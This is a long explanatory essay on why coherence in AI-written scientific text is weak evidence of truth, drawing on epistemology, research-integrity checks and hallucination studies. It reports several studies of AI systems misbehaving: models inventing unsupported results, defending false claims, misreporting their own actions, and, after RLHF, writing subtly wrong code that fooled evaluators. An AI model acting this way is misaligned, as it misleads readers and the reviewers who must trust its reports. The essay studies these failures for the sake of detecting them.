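# Internal Coherence as a Misleading Signal in AI-Generated Scientific Claims

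## What is a coherent but ungrounded scientific claim?

A coherent but ungrounded scientific claim fits the rest of the text it appears in but has no support outside that text. The percentages may match the counts, the discussion may explain the results and the conclusion may follow, but no experiment, dataset, source or valid proof supports the claim. People have always been able to write such claims, but the problem matters more now because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write an entire, internally consistent paper whether or not anyone did the work it describes. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 230 publications and institutional records and concluded that the production of papers can now increase quickly, while checking the evidence in them still takes a lot of work.

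Here is an invented abstract. No such trial took place.

> We randomly assigned 120 patients to a new drug or a placebo, 60 to each arm. Twenty-four patients (40%) recovered on the drug and 12 (20%) on the placebo, a risk ratio of 2.0 (p ≈ 0.02).

A reader can check all of these figures with a calculator. Twenty-four is 40% of 60, and 12 is 20%. The risk ratio is one recovery rate divided by the other, so 2.0 is correct. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect, and the usual chi-squared test gives 0.017. The author had to choose only four numbers, the sizes of the two arms and the two counts of recoveries, and the rest can be calculated from them. The agreement among the figures shows that the arithmetic is correct, but not that anybody treated a patient, since they would agree equally well if no patient existed.

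### Consistency, coherence and fluency

A text is internally consistent if no part of it contradicts another part. The abstract would fail this test if it gave 45% as the recovery rate for 24 patients out of 60. Inconsistencies like this are common in papers written by people, and researchers built tools to find them well before language models could write papers. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes two such tools. The GRIM test flags averages that are impossible for the stated number of participants. Statcheck recomputes p-values from the statistics printed next to them. When it was run on roughly 250,000 p-values from psychology papers, about half of the papers had at least one inconsistency. Both tools are useful, but neither can show whether a number came from the experiment that supposedly produced it.

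The parts of a coherent text support one another, meaning that they explain each other or make each other more likely. Consistency is a weaker requirement, which even two unrelated truths can meet, such as one about penguins and one about interest rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, which Erik Olsson revised in 2025, sets out the main proposals for defining this support. A. C. Ewing, writing in 1934, required each statement to follow logically from the others taken together. Part of the invented abstract meets even this standard, since a reader can deduce any one of "60 patients", "24 recoveries" and "40%" from the other two. C. I. Lewis's 1946 definition is looser and closer to how papers work. It requires only that the other statements, taken together, raise the probability of each one. Suppose the abstract also reported that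 the drug blocks an enzyme known to slow recovery, and that patients with more of the drug in their blood recovered more often. Neither statement follows logically from the recovery counts, but each makes the others easier to believe.

Philosophers called coherentists hold that fitting together in this way is what justifies a set of beliefs. An old objection to them applies to the abstract. For any coherent system of statements, there can be another that is just as coherent and contradicts it. If we swap the two arms, so that 12 patients recover on the drug and 24 on the placebo, and rewrite the sentence about the enzyme to match, the new abstract is as coherent as the old one but reports that the drug does harm. Most coherentists have answered, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience, such as observations, which lets in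 something from outside the system.

Fluency is how easily a reader takes in a text, whatever its content. It depends on wording and layout, so a writer can change it without changing the evidence. *Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026) largely isolated fluency, although the language models it tested also chose which findings to report. Three models each wrote a new abstract for 15 published urology studies, working from the body of each paper. Eight urologists then read all 60 abstracts, including the human originals, without being told which were which. They recognised the AI-written abstracts 49.3% of the time, and their credibility ratings did not differ between human and AI authorship. In an older experiment, *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts* (2023), blinded reviewers recognised 68% of the generated abstracts, though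 the two designs differ too much for a strict comparison.

Text can also be fluent without being coherent. *Science or Slop?* (2026) paired 390 AI-generated papers with human-written papers on the same research problems and measured how the reasoning connected across each paper. Some of these measures, used alone, distinguished the AI-generated paper in a pair from the human one with up to 90.5% accuracy. Smooth sentences had hidden breaks in the argument that were visible only across the whole paper. A reviewer who looks for incoherence will therefore catch some bad AI-written work, but a bad paper without such breaks is harder to catch.

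### Grounding, soundness and truth

Grounding is the link from a claim to something outside the text that supports it, and an ungrounded claim has no such link. A statement about earlier research needs a source that contains it, a reported result needs data or a run of code, and a theorem needs a valid proof. For the invented trial, grounding would consist of patient records, the list that assigned patients to arms, and the analysis that turned the records into counts.

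A paper can have one kind of grounding and lack another. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), a study of how to detect made-up results tables, created realistic fake papers to test detection. It sampled references from a real line of research in language processing and gave their abstracts to the language model GPT-4o, along with a template for a paper with results tables. The resulting papers had genuine research themes, plausible problem settings and properly laid-out tables, but the numbers in those tables came from no experiment. *TAB-AUDIT* describes the papers as literature-grounded but not experiment-grounded. They are a clear example of coherent but ungrounded text, and a reader who checked only the references would find nothing wrong.

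A claim also has to be linked to the right evidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims in papers that AI systems had written after running their own experiments. About four in five of the numbers without proper support did appear somewhere in the system's files, but they belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Similarly, the 24 recoveries in the abstract could be real recoveries from a trial of another drug, so finding "24" in the files would not show that the claim is supported.

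A conclusion can be unsound even when the evidence for it is fully grounded. A paper or proof is sound when its conclusions follow from evidence or premises that hold. If the 120 patients existed and the counts were accurate, but the doctors had quietly given the drug to the healthier half, every number would be grounded and the conclusion that the drug doubles recovery would still be unsound.

A coherent but ungrounded claim can still be true. The drug might double the recovery rate even though nobody ever tested it. The invented abstract would then be correct by luck, but it would still have given its readers no reason to believe the claim.

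### Text from models and agents

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes by repeating this prediction, adding a word or part of a word each time. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The newest systems also generate intermediate steps before they give a final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits this technique with particular gains in mathematics, coding and science. None of this requires a dataset to exist before the model writes about it, and in practice models sometimes describe datasets that don't exist.

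An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps with tools. It might download data, write a program, run it, fix it based on the output, and then write up the result as a paper. This makes the reader's problem subtler, because an agent can do real experiments, and a number in its paper may come straight from one. A reader could check this in the research's artefacts, which are the code, data, logs and intermediate files it leaves behind. But Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that the people who read an agent's report often never see them.

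A scientist who makes up 120 patients is committing fabrication. In the United States, the Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2025) oversees the rules against this for research that the Public Health Service supports. The rules define fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". A finding of misconduct requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and honest error does not count.

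A model can produce unsupported text without anyone intending to deceive. *Paper Pilot* (2026), which presents a system for writing traceable manuscripts, includes a small test of "result grounding", meaning that reported numbers must be traceable to the study's own data. Each of three scenarios supplied a small results table and a request for a results section reporting five findings, some of which the table could not support. Without safeguards, GPT-4o-mini produced a number for every unsupported finding and GPT-5.2 did so for 73% of them. These included p-values below 0.001 and running times in milliseconds that appeared nowhere in the data, and neither model flagged any of the gaps. A check on the output considerably reduced the share of made-up numbers. Three scenarios with synthetic data cannot establish a rate for real papers, but they show that an ordinary request for a results section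 can be enough to make a model invent numbers.

Researchers who study AI text often write "fabricated" whether or not anyone intended to deceive. "Ungrounded" is safer because it leaves intent open. Language models may sometimes have intent, in so far as the word applies to them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite experiments in which models under pressure strategically misreported their own actions. A human author who did not plan to deceive may still be responsible. ORI's definition of recklessness covers reporting results with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, which on a plain reading could include a scientist who submits a model's numbers without checking them. Reviewers who might catch a fraud by the author's evasiveness will see none in an author who sincerely believes in the paper.

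### What reviewers normally see

Scientific papers usually reach readers as preprints or as peer-reviewed publications. A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post online before peer review, or without it. In peer review, a journal or conference sends the manuscript to a few researchers in the field, who assess it and recommend whether to publish it.

In its reviewer guidelines, NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rightly asks whether a submission is technically sound and whether its claims are well supported. But reviewers mostly have to answer from the manuscript, and NeurIPS does not require them to read the supplementary material. *Peer review of clinical and translational research manuscripts* explains that medical journals rarely require data and code, so a statistical reviewer can judge whether the described method is appropriate but cannot be accountable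 for whether the researchers carried it out correctly. Even when code is available, running it takes time. In *Reproducibility and replicability in research*, a survey of 452 professors by Chakravorti, Koneru and Rajtmajer (2025), one engineer admitted to being unwilling to run code as a reviewer because of time pressure.

Bramley (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given you*, measured this for clinical trials, the kind of paper the invented abstract imitates. Among 68 trial manuscripts under consideration at *Anaesthesia*, 78% did not mention whether individual patient data were available, and 97% did not mention code. But when the journal asked, 87% of authors supplied patient data, and six teams found errors in their own manuscripts after the request.

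In *No raw data, no science*, Tsuyoshi Miyakawa describes having less success when he asked for raw data as editor of *Molecular Brain*. He made 41 requests, typically when results looked "too beautiful to be true", and researchers withdrew 21 of the manuscripts without providing any data. He chose suspicious papers, so the rate can't be applied to science as a whole, and a withdrawal doesn't prove that the data never existed. But by asking, both editors learned something they had not learned from the manuscripts alone. Neither study was about AI; reviewers already took the link between text and data largely on trust when a person had to write every paper.

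### Proofs, and AI-written work that is right

Mathematics differs from medicine here because a written proof contains the grounds for its claim. A reader with enough skill and patience can check every step without a laboratory. Patience is the main limit, and under the NeurIPS guidelines, reviewers of theoretical papers are not expected to verify every line.

A proof assistant is software that does this checking. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program accepts the proof only if every step follows by the rules. *A Resolution of Erdős Problem 768* (2026) includes a careful report of such a check. It states that the formal theorem matches the one in the paper and adds no extra hypotheses, and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms and never uses "sorry", the keyword that lets an author leave a step unproved. The author produced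 the formal version with Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, and audited it. A check of this kind still leaves some questions to human judgement.

Proof assistants have helped to confirm some AI-written mathematics that few people would have accepted on appearance alone. Erdős Problem 1196 concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. Each member *a* is given the weight 1/(*a* log *a*). In 1966 Paul Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if every member of the set is very large, the weights add up to at most barely more than 1. The best bound anyone had proved was about 1.399.

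In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro a 60-year-old math problem in a single prompt and got back a correct proof. But according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman called the raw output "actually quite poor" and said an expert had to sift through it to work out what it meant.

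The coherent and true version came a few weeks later, when Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, including Price, Lichtman and Terence Tao, rebuilt the argument in readable form in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026). Their proof starts from a large number and repeatedly divides it by randomly chosen factors. Each number in the resulting chain divides the one before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them, and this limit gives a bound on the sum. The same method settled a second conjecture from 1966 and gave a short new proof of a third result. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that an AI agent from the company Math Inc. formalised the solution of problem 1196 in roughly 4,000 lines of Lean.

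AI systems now produce first-rate, correct results, including some that specialists had failed to reach for decades. The version that Lichtman found so poor already proved the conjecture, though rewriting made the proof far easier to read and to use elsewhere. Knowing that a machine wrote a text is not enough to judge whether its claims are sound, and in this case the poor writing would have wrongly suggested that they were not.

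## When is coherence evidence that a claim is true?

A contradiction in a paper shows that at least one of its statements is false. The absence of contradictions shows much less, because false statements can be consistent with one another. The GRIM test, which flags impossible averages, relies on this asymmetry. Suppose 25 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 5, and a paper reports their mean answer as 3.47. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 86 gives 3.44 and a total of 87 gives 3.48, so no 25 answers can have a mean of 3.47. The paper has reported something incorrectly, though the cause may only be a typing error or participants who skipped the question.

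*The GRIM Test* introduces the method and applies it to 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals. The method could check only 71 of them, of which 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean and 16 contained several.

Passing the test can be weak evidence or no evidence at all. If 25 participants give whole-number answers, their mean can have only 25 of the 100 possible two-digit endings (.00, .04, .08 and so on). Someone who makes up a plausible mean without calculating it has about a one in four chance of passing, while a correctly reported mean always passes. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false, is therefore about 4. But someone who invents 25 answers and then calculates their mean will also always pass. In that case the likelihood ratio is 1, and a pass is no evidence that the data are real.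 An AI agent can invent a dataset and analyse it with a few lines of code, and all the resulting means and percentages will agree.

### Witnesses who tell the same story

Coherence can nevertheless be strong evidence. The standard example comes from a 1946 passage by the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, which may be improbable to begin with. A lying witness has a huge number of stories to choose from, so two of them are unlikely to choose the same one. Lewis compared agreement by chance to repeatedly drawing the only white marble from a very large lot. The best explanation of the witnesses' agreement is that they are telling the truth.

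Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.1 before anyone reports it, and each witness would report it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Each report is then four times as likely if the claim is true, so each independent report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4. The odds start at 1 to 9. One report raises them to 4 to 9, which is a probability of 0.31. A second raises them to 16 to 9, or 0.64, and a third brings the probability to 0.88.

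Now suppose the second witness repeats whatever the first one says. The second report would match the first whether or not the claim is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.31. It would stay there even if a hundred people repeated the story. If the second witness copies half the time and otherwise reports independently, the second report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and the probability rises to only 0.40.

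Two reports are independent here if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning what one witness reported doesn't change what we expect the other to report. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) defends this definition at length. In symbols, if *A* is the claim and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the reports, P(*E*₂ | *E*₁, *A*) = P(*E*₂ | *A*), and the same holds if *A* is false. Independent reports can still be related through the claim. In the example, hearing the first report raises the chance of hearing the second from 26% to 38%, because it makes the claim more likely. Independence only rules out other connections between the reports.

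Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, use a murder case to describe two connections between witnesses that make their agreement weak evidence. One witness reports that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. Together, the reports implicate the butler. But they may fit together because the witnesses met beforehand and agreed on a story. Or all three may have seen only the jacket, and two of them, possibly in good faith, inferred the knife and the affair from it and reported those instead.

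### BonJour and the isolation objection

Laurence BonJour gave agreement a larger role than Lewis did. In his 1985 coherence theory of justification, a belief is justified by belonging to a coherent system. The obvious worry, known as the isolation objection, is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it is hard to see how it could show that they match the world outside them.

BonJour's reply relied on beliefs that simply occur to a person without being inferred, such as the belief that there is a red book on the desk. He argued that if many such beliefs arise independently and agree closely enough, the only available explanation is that they are true. He thought this would work even if none of the beliefs had any credibility to begin with, which Lewis had denied.

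The arithmetic supports Lewis. A report with no credibility is just as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so a thousand independent reports of this kind leave odds of 1 to 9 unchanged. Michael Huemer published an argument of this kind in 1997, and Olsson extended it to witnesses who report different facts. Independent agreement can strengthen reports only if they already have some credibility. BonJour later moved away from coherentism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* describes as a minority position among epistemologists.

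### When one author writes all the parts

A paper can contain dozens of statements that support one another and still provide only one source of evidence. In the invented drug trial, the findings about the enzyme and the blood levels support the reported 24 recoveries. If three laboratories had established these things without seeing each other's results, their agreement would be strong evidence that the claims were true. But a writer who has already put down 24 recoveries and wants a convincing paper will choose an enzyme and a blood result that fit, whether or not the drug works.

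Lewis required independence because a coherent set of statements may be "fabricated out of whole cloth, the way a novelist writes a novel", and its coherence is then no evidence of fact. If it were, he pointed out, unreliable witnesses would serve the truth by getting together to coordinate their stories. A language model generates each sentence based on the ones before it, which is enough to explain why its sentences fit together, whether or not they are true.

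Coherence in a single-author paper can still be evidence. A team that really measured the enzyme might have found that the drug did nothing to it, which would have fit poorly with the recovery figures, so a measurement that does fit them supports the claim. But the finished sentence reads the same whether the team measured the result or wrote it to fit. Suppose a reader accepts the first result as an ordinary report, with a likelihood ratio of 4, but thinks it equally likely that the second was measured separately or written to fit. Like someone listening to the witness who copies half the time, this reader should settle on a probability of about 0.40 instead of 0.64. If the first result may be invented as well, even 0.40 is too high.

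The number of tables, analyses or supporting paragraphs is a poor guide to the number of independent sources. The same is true of the number of favourable reviews, including reviews by AI systems that tend to make the same mistakes.

### Added detail

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield gave another argument against the link between coherence and truth in 1994. In their example, a detective has good evidence that a Mr. Dunnit committed a murder, including testimony from several credible witnesses who say they saw him do it. But another credible witness reports seeing him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the last witness mistook for him. The detective's beliefs now fit together much better. But the detective has added a belief that the old ones did not imply, so the probability that all of the beliefs are true has gone down.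 Klein and Warfield concluded that coherence by itself does not lead to truth.

The step about probability is correct. "The drug works by blocking the enzyme" cannot be more probable than "the drug works", since the first can only be true if the second is. People often judge the more detailed story more likely, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, accepted the proof but considered the probability of individual beliefs rather than of the whole set. Learning about the twin makes Dunnit's guilt more likely, even though the complete story is less likely to be true in every detail.

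A second reply is that Klein and Warfield left out some of the evidence. The detective has a set of statements but also knows that somebody reported them, and a new report can raise the probability of the old statements. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane reports that a pet called Tweety is a bird, and Carl reports that Tweety cannot fly. Together these reports seem odd until Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin.

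Suppose 1% of pets are flightless birds, all of them penguins. Another 98% are either birds that fly or flightless animals that aren't birds, and the last 1% are flying animals that aren't birds, such as bats. Each report is independent and four times as likely if it is true as if it is false. After Jane and Carl have spoken, the probability that both are right is 0.04. After Rick's report, the probability that all three are right is 0.14. The longer, more coherent story is now more probable than the shorter one was before Rick spoke.

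This works only if Rick is a separate source. If Jane had told the whole story herself and added the penguin to explain the oddity, the version with the penguin could not be more probable than the version without it. An author who adds a mechanism to a made-up result does the same thing. The mechanism makes the paper more coherent, but it is also another claim that may be false.

### Can a measure of coherence track truth?

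Tomoji Shogenji proposed a simple measure of coherence in 1999. It divides the probability that two statements are both true by the probability they would have of both being true if they were unrelated:

P(*A* and *B*) / (P(*A*) × P(*B*))

If 20 of 100 candidate drugs block a certain enzyme, 10 speed up recovery and 8 do both, the measure gives 0.08 / (0.2 × 0.1) = 4. Four times as many drugs have both properties as the 2 we would expect if the properties were unrelated, so "this drug blocks the enzyme" and "this drug speeds up recovery" are quite coherent. A value of 1 would mean that neither statement makes the other more or less likely, and a value below 1 that each makes the other less likely.

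Shogenji's measure gives higher scores to more specific agreement. If there are ten equally likely suspects and two witnesses both name Steve, the score is 1 / 0.1 = 10. If both say only that it was Steve, Martin or David, the score is 1 / 0.3, about 3.3. A rival measure, which divides the probability that both statements are true by the probability that at least one is, gives 1 in both cases because the witnesses agree completely. Olsson suggests that the rival measure reflects how much the statements agree, while Shogenji's reflects how striking their agreement is.

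Neither formula accounts for where the statements came from. The drug and enzyme statements score 4 whether two laboratories established them or one person made them both up. Two theorems show that, even among independent sources of equal quality, no measure of this kind can guarantee in general that the more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true.

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, assume that the sources are independent, equally reliable and better than chance but not perfect. They then show that four further assumptions cannot all hold:

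- The coherence of a set depends only on the probabilities of its statements and their combinations.
- We can rank any two sets by coherence.
- The ranking covers sets of several statements, and not only single ones.
- If other things are equal, we should have more confidence in the more coherent set.

The proof compares two sets, X and Y, of three statements each. Each set starts with a 5% chance that all three of its statements are true.

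| | Set X | Set Y |
|---|---|---|
| All three true, before any reports | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| All three true, after reports ten times likelier if true | 61% | 65% |
| All three true, after reports twice as likely if true | 17% | 15% |

Good sources seldom make two mistakes at once, so the main danger with them is that exactly one statement is false, which is more likely in X. Poor sources often make two mistakes, which counts against Y. A measure that ranks X as more coherent therefore gives the wrong answer when the sources are good, and one that ranks Y higher gives the wrong answer when they are poor. Bovens and Hartmann think the weakest assumption is that we can rank any two sets. In their theory, they rank one set above another only if it does better at every level of reliability, so they leave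 pairs like X and Y unranked.

Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, reached a similar result for an even simpler case, in which two independent witnesses make the same statement. Each witness is either completely reliable or completely unreliable, and we don't know which. An unreliable witness makes the statement with a probability equal to its prior probability, regardless of whether it is true. If *h* is that prior probability and *r* is the probability that a witness is reliable, the probability of the statement after both reports is

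(*h* + *r*(1 − *h*))² / (*h* + *r*²(1 − *h*))

When witnesses agree on a statement and each has an even chance of being reliable, a surprising statement (*h* = 0.1) ends up more probable than a less surprising one (*h* = 1/3), at 0.93 against 0.89, because unreliable witnesses would rarely have agreed on the surprising statement by chance. But if each witness has only a 10% chance of being reliable, the surprising statement ends up less probable, at 0.33 against 0.47. Agreement on the surprising statement is more coherent by Shogenji's measure in both cases, so the measure fails as a guide to probability in the second.

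Olsson proved that every measure that distinguishes between such cases of agreement fails for some value of *r*. He assumed that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the statements, and he kept *r* the same in each comparison while letting *h* vary. Bovens and Hartmann, by contrast, held the prior probability of the whole set fixed. Olsson's theorem does not apply to a measure that gives every case of complete agreement the same score, as the rival to Shogenji's does, but such a measure cannot help us choose between those cases.

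Both theorems assume conditions that favour coherence, namely that the sources are independent and individually credible. A paper written entirely by one author may meet neither condition. Software that scores papers for coherence may be good at finding badly argued ones, but we cannot rank the rest by how likely they are to be true without also knowing something about the sources.

### What defenders of coherence can still claim

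The theorems do not undermine Lewis's witness example. If each report makes the claim somewhat more likely and the reports are independent, their agreement always supports the claim more than either report does alone. This follows from probability theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and it accounts for the rise from 0.31 to 0.64. The impossibility results concern the stronger idea that degrees of coherence could rank sets of reports by probability. Even that idea works fairly well as a rule of thumb. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one for almost all the established measures.

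Some philosophers reject the assumptions instead. Huemer came to think his 1997 argument against coherentism was mistaken, and in 2011 he proposed different definitions of independence and of a report without credibility. Under these definitions, agreement can raise the probability of a claim, but he did not show that it must. This approach also has a major drawback, because it gives up a standard definition of independence that has been very useful in both philosophy and computer science.

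In Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence, a hypothesis coheres with what it explains, and hypotheses that together explain something cohere with each other, though less strongly the more hypotheses the explanation needs. Rival explanations of the same fact usually conflict. The task is to accept some statements and reject others so as to satisfy as many of these relations as possible. Observation reports start with some acceptability of their own, so the theory does not rely on coherence alone.

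In *Coherence, Truth, and the Development of Scientific Knowledge* (2007), Thagard argues that explanatory coherence leads to at least approximate truth when the explanations describe mechanisms. A theory gets closer to the truth as it explains more phenomena and as researchers discover the deeper mechanisms that underlie those it first described. For instance, if the enzyme explanation were right, it might also account for recovery from a related disease, and chemists might work out how the drug attaches to the enzyme.

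Thagard's account describes well how scientists come to trust a theory, and each of those extensions is a chance for the theory to fail. The account helps much less with a single manuscript, because the writer can also make up the related disease and the chemistry. Thagard gives every observation report some initial credit, including invented ones. Olsson makes the related objection that Thagard applies coherence to bare statements, when what matters is that somebody has reported them.

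Shogenji came to doubt that coherence itself makes a hypothesis more probable. In *Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?*, Shogenji (2007) argues that a higher degree of coherence goes with a more probable hypothesis because it indicates that the individual pieces of evidence support the hypothesis more strongly. If so, the value of coherence as an indicator can change. Suppose that 90% of sound papers are coherent but only 30% of invented ones are, because consistent invention takes skill and effort. Finding that a paper is coherent then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of its being sound. If language models raise the share of invented papers that are coherent to 90%, the ratio falls to 1, even though sound papers are as coherent as before.

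## Why do AI systems write coherent text that lacks support?

### Predicting text that fits

To predict the next word well, a language model has to learn how the parts of human writing agree with one another. Language models used to be incapable of even simple agreement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the trigram models of the 1980s, which predicted each word from only the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model could use only "out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", so it had to be wrong at least half the time across the "she" and "he" versions of the sentence.

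A current model can take into account all of the paper written so far. Once it has written that 24 of 60 patients recovered, it is far more likely to continue with "40%" than "45%", and more likely to write a hopeful discussion section than a gloomy one. The earlier text contains everything the model needs to keep the paper consistent in this way. For the reported results to be accurate, the patients would have to have been treated, and the model would need access to their records.

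Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained this way will state some falsehoods, known as hallucinations, even if its training text contains no errors. Their main example is birthdays, which follow no learnable pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been through this first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen only once is a good estimate of how often the next one will be new. Asked about a new birthday, a model that imitates its training text will usually give a date, and almost every date is wrong. The same problem arises with the result of an experiment that nobody has run, because no text contains it.

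The same researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different incorrect title and year, though any one of these answers would have looked plausible alone.

Writing one word at a time is not enough to explain these errors, because people also speak one word at a time, and the proof covers any model fitted closely to the distribution of its training text, however it generates text. The errors are also avoidable. A program that answered only from a fixed database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate, although it could not write a paper.

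### Errors that snowball

A model's earlier sentences become part of the text it continues, so later sentences tend to agree with an early mistake. Zhang, Press and colleagues demonstrated this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) with three sets of 500 yes/no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, another whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the third whether a list of flights connected two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 almost always began with "Yes" or "No" before working through the problem. ChatGPT was right about 40% of the time and GPT-4 only 17%.

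After giving wrong answers, ChatGPT and GPT-4 defended them with false details. When asked whether 10,733 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly said no and factored it into 3 × 3577, which equals 10,731. But when asked in a separate conversation whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, it correctly said no. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims when it saw them in isolation, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. So the models often made these claims despite having the knowledge to reject them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they did so because training favours continuations that are consistent with the preceding text.

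The questions were chosen to be ones that a model cannot answer in a single step, so the low scores are weak evidence about ordinary use. Asking the models to think step by step made them much more accurate. But when GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, it produced snowballed claims about 95% of the time.

Later researchers planted the errors themselves, which is a better test of cause and effect. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up. They then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. The larger this share, the more often the model made a mistake at the hundredth turn. These were new mistakes, because the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even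 if that total was wrong. Larger models were no less prone to this, but "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, were not affected by their earlier mistakes.

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, had less reassuring results with harder problems. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. When the conversation already contained a wrong answer, from the user or from the model, performance fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. Gemini 2.5 Pro was allowed some thinking, though not much. The results may differ because a thinking model can easily redo a sum from a list in front of it, whereas Nam and colleagues usually planted the model's own most common mistake on a problem, which it was presumably likely to repeat.

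Snowballing also happens in long factual answers. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied openly available models and found that a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be false if the claim before it was false. The ratio rose with model size. On one test, however, the largest model in the Qwen3 family was much more accurate throughout its answers than the smallest, so Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is misleading. The smallest model's error rate rose from 63% at the start of an answer to about 72% at the end, while the largest model's more than doubled, from 11% to about 28%. Someone who checked only the largest model's opening claims would therefore have trusted the rest too much.

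The later errors were also harder to detect. A model's uncertainty about the next word jumped when it began a false claim, but fell by half within about a word. One common detection method is to ask a model the same question repeatedly and measure how much the meaning of its answers varies. This signal was about 30% weaker for false claims that directly followed other false claims than for the first in a run, since by then the model was confidently continuing an account it had already started.

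### Training on human approval

After the first stage of training, developers usually train a model on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This method rewards correct answers only to the extent that people can recognise them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes an experiment in which people with limited time judged a model's answers before and after RLHF, and the researchers compared these judgements with the known correct ones. Although the training was not designed to produce deception, in the programming task the models learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators had devised. These programs contained fewer of the common errors that people check for, and were harder to read. Human approval therefore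 favours output that gets past the evaluator, which isn't always fluent and, in code, can be difficult to inspect.

A related problem is that models tend to agree with users at the expense of the facts, which is called sycophancy. Nam and colleagues cite several studies, some from 2026, as evidence that human preference data and training for social warmth probably encourage it. In their own experiments, models reversed their position on controversial topics after seeing the opposite view in the conversation. A scientist who asks a model why a drug works may get an explanation even if the drug doesn't work.

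RLHF has also made models more truthful in some ways. Kalai and colleagues note that it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which evaluators can spot. A made-up recovery rate is much harder to spot because it looks like a real one.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also compare their models on standard tests, most of which give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right will score 0.1 on average by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know", so guessing is the better strategy however small the chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential tests gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave it partial credit but could still score it below a fairly good answer that contained a hallucination.

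They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and taking off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points, so a model with 60% confidence would lose 3 points on average by answering. Some human exams have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the main tests that developers compete on, because a few separate tests for hallucination would not outweigh all the others.

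The argument shows how a model should behave to get the best score, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from this incentive. Models did behave this way in the *Paper Pilot* experiment, where they made up missing numbers instead of reporting the gaps. A model does much the same when it offers a faulty proof although it could have said that it had not found one.

### Does written reasoning show how a model reached its answer?

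A model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, can show a reviewer where a claim came from only if it is faithful, meaning that the written steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. GPT-4's factorisation of 10,733 cannot have been the reason for its "No", because the model wrote it after answering. Steps written before an answer can also be unfaithful.

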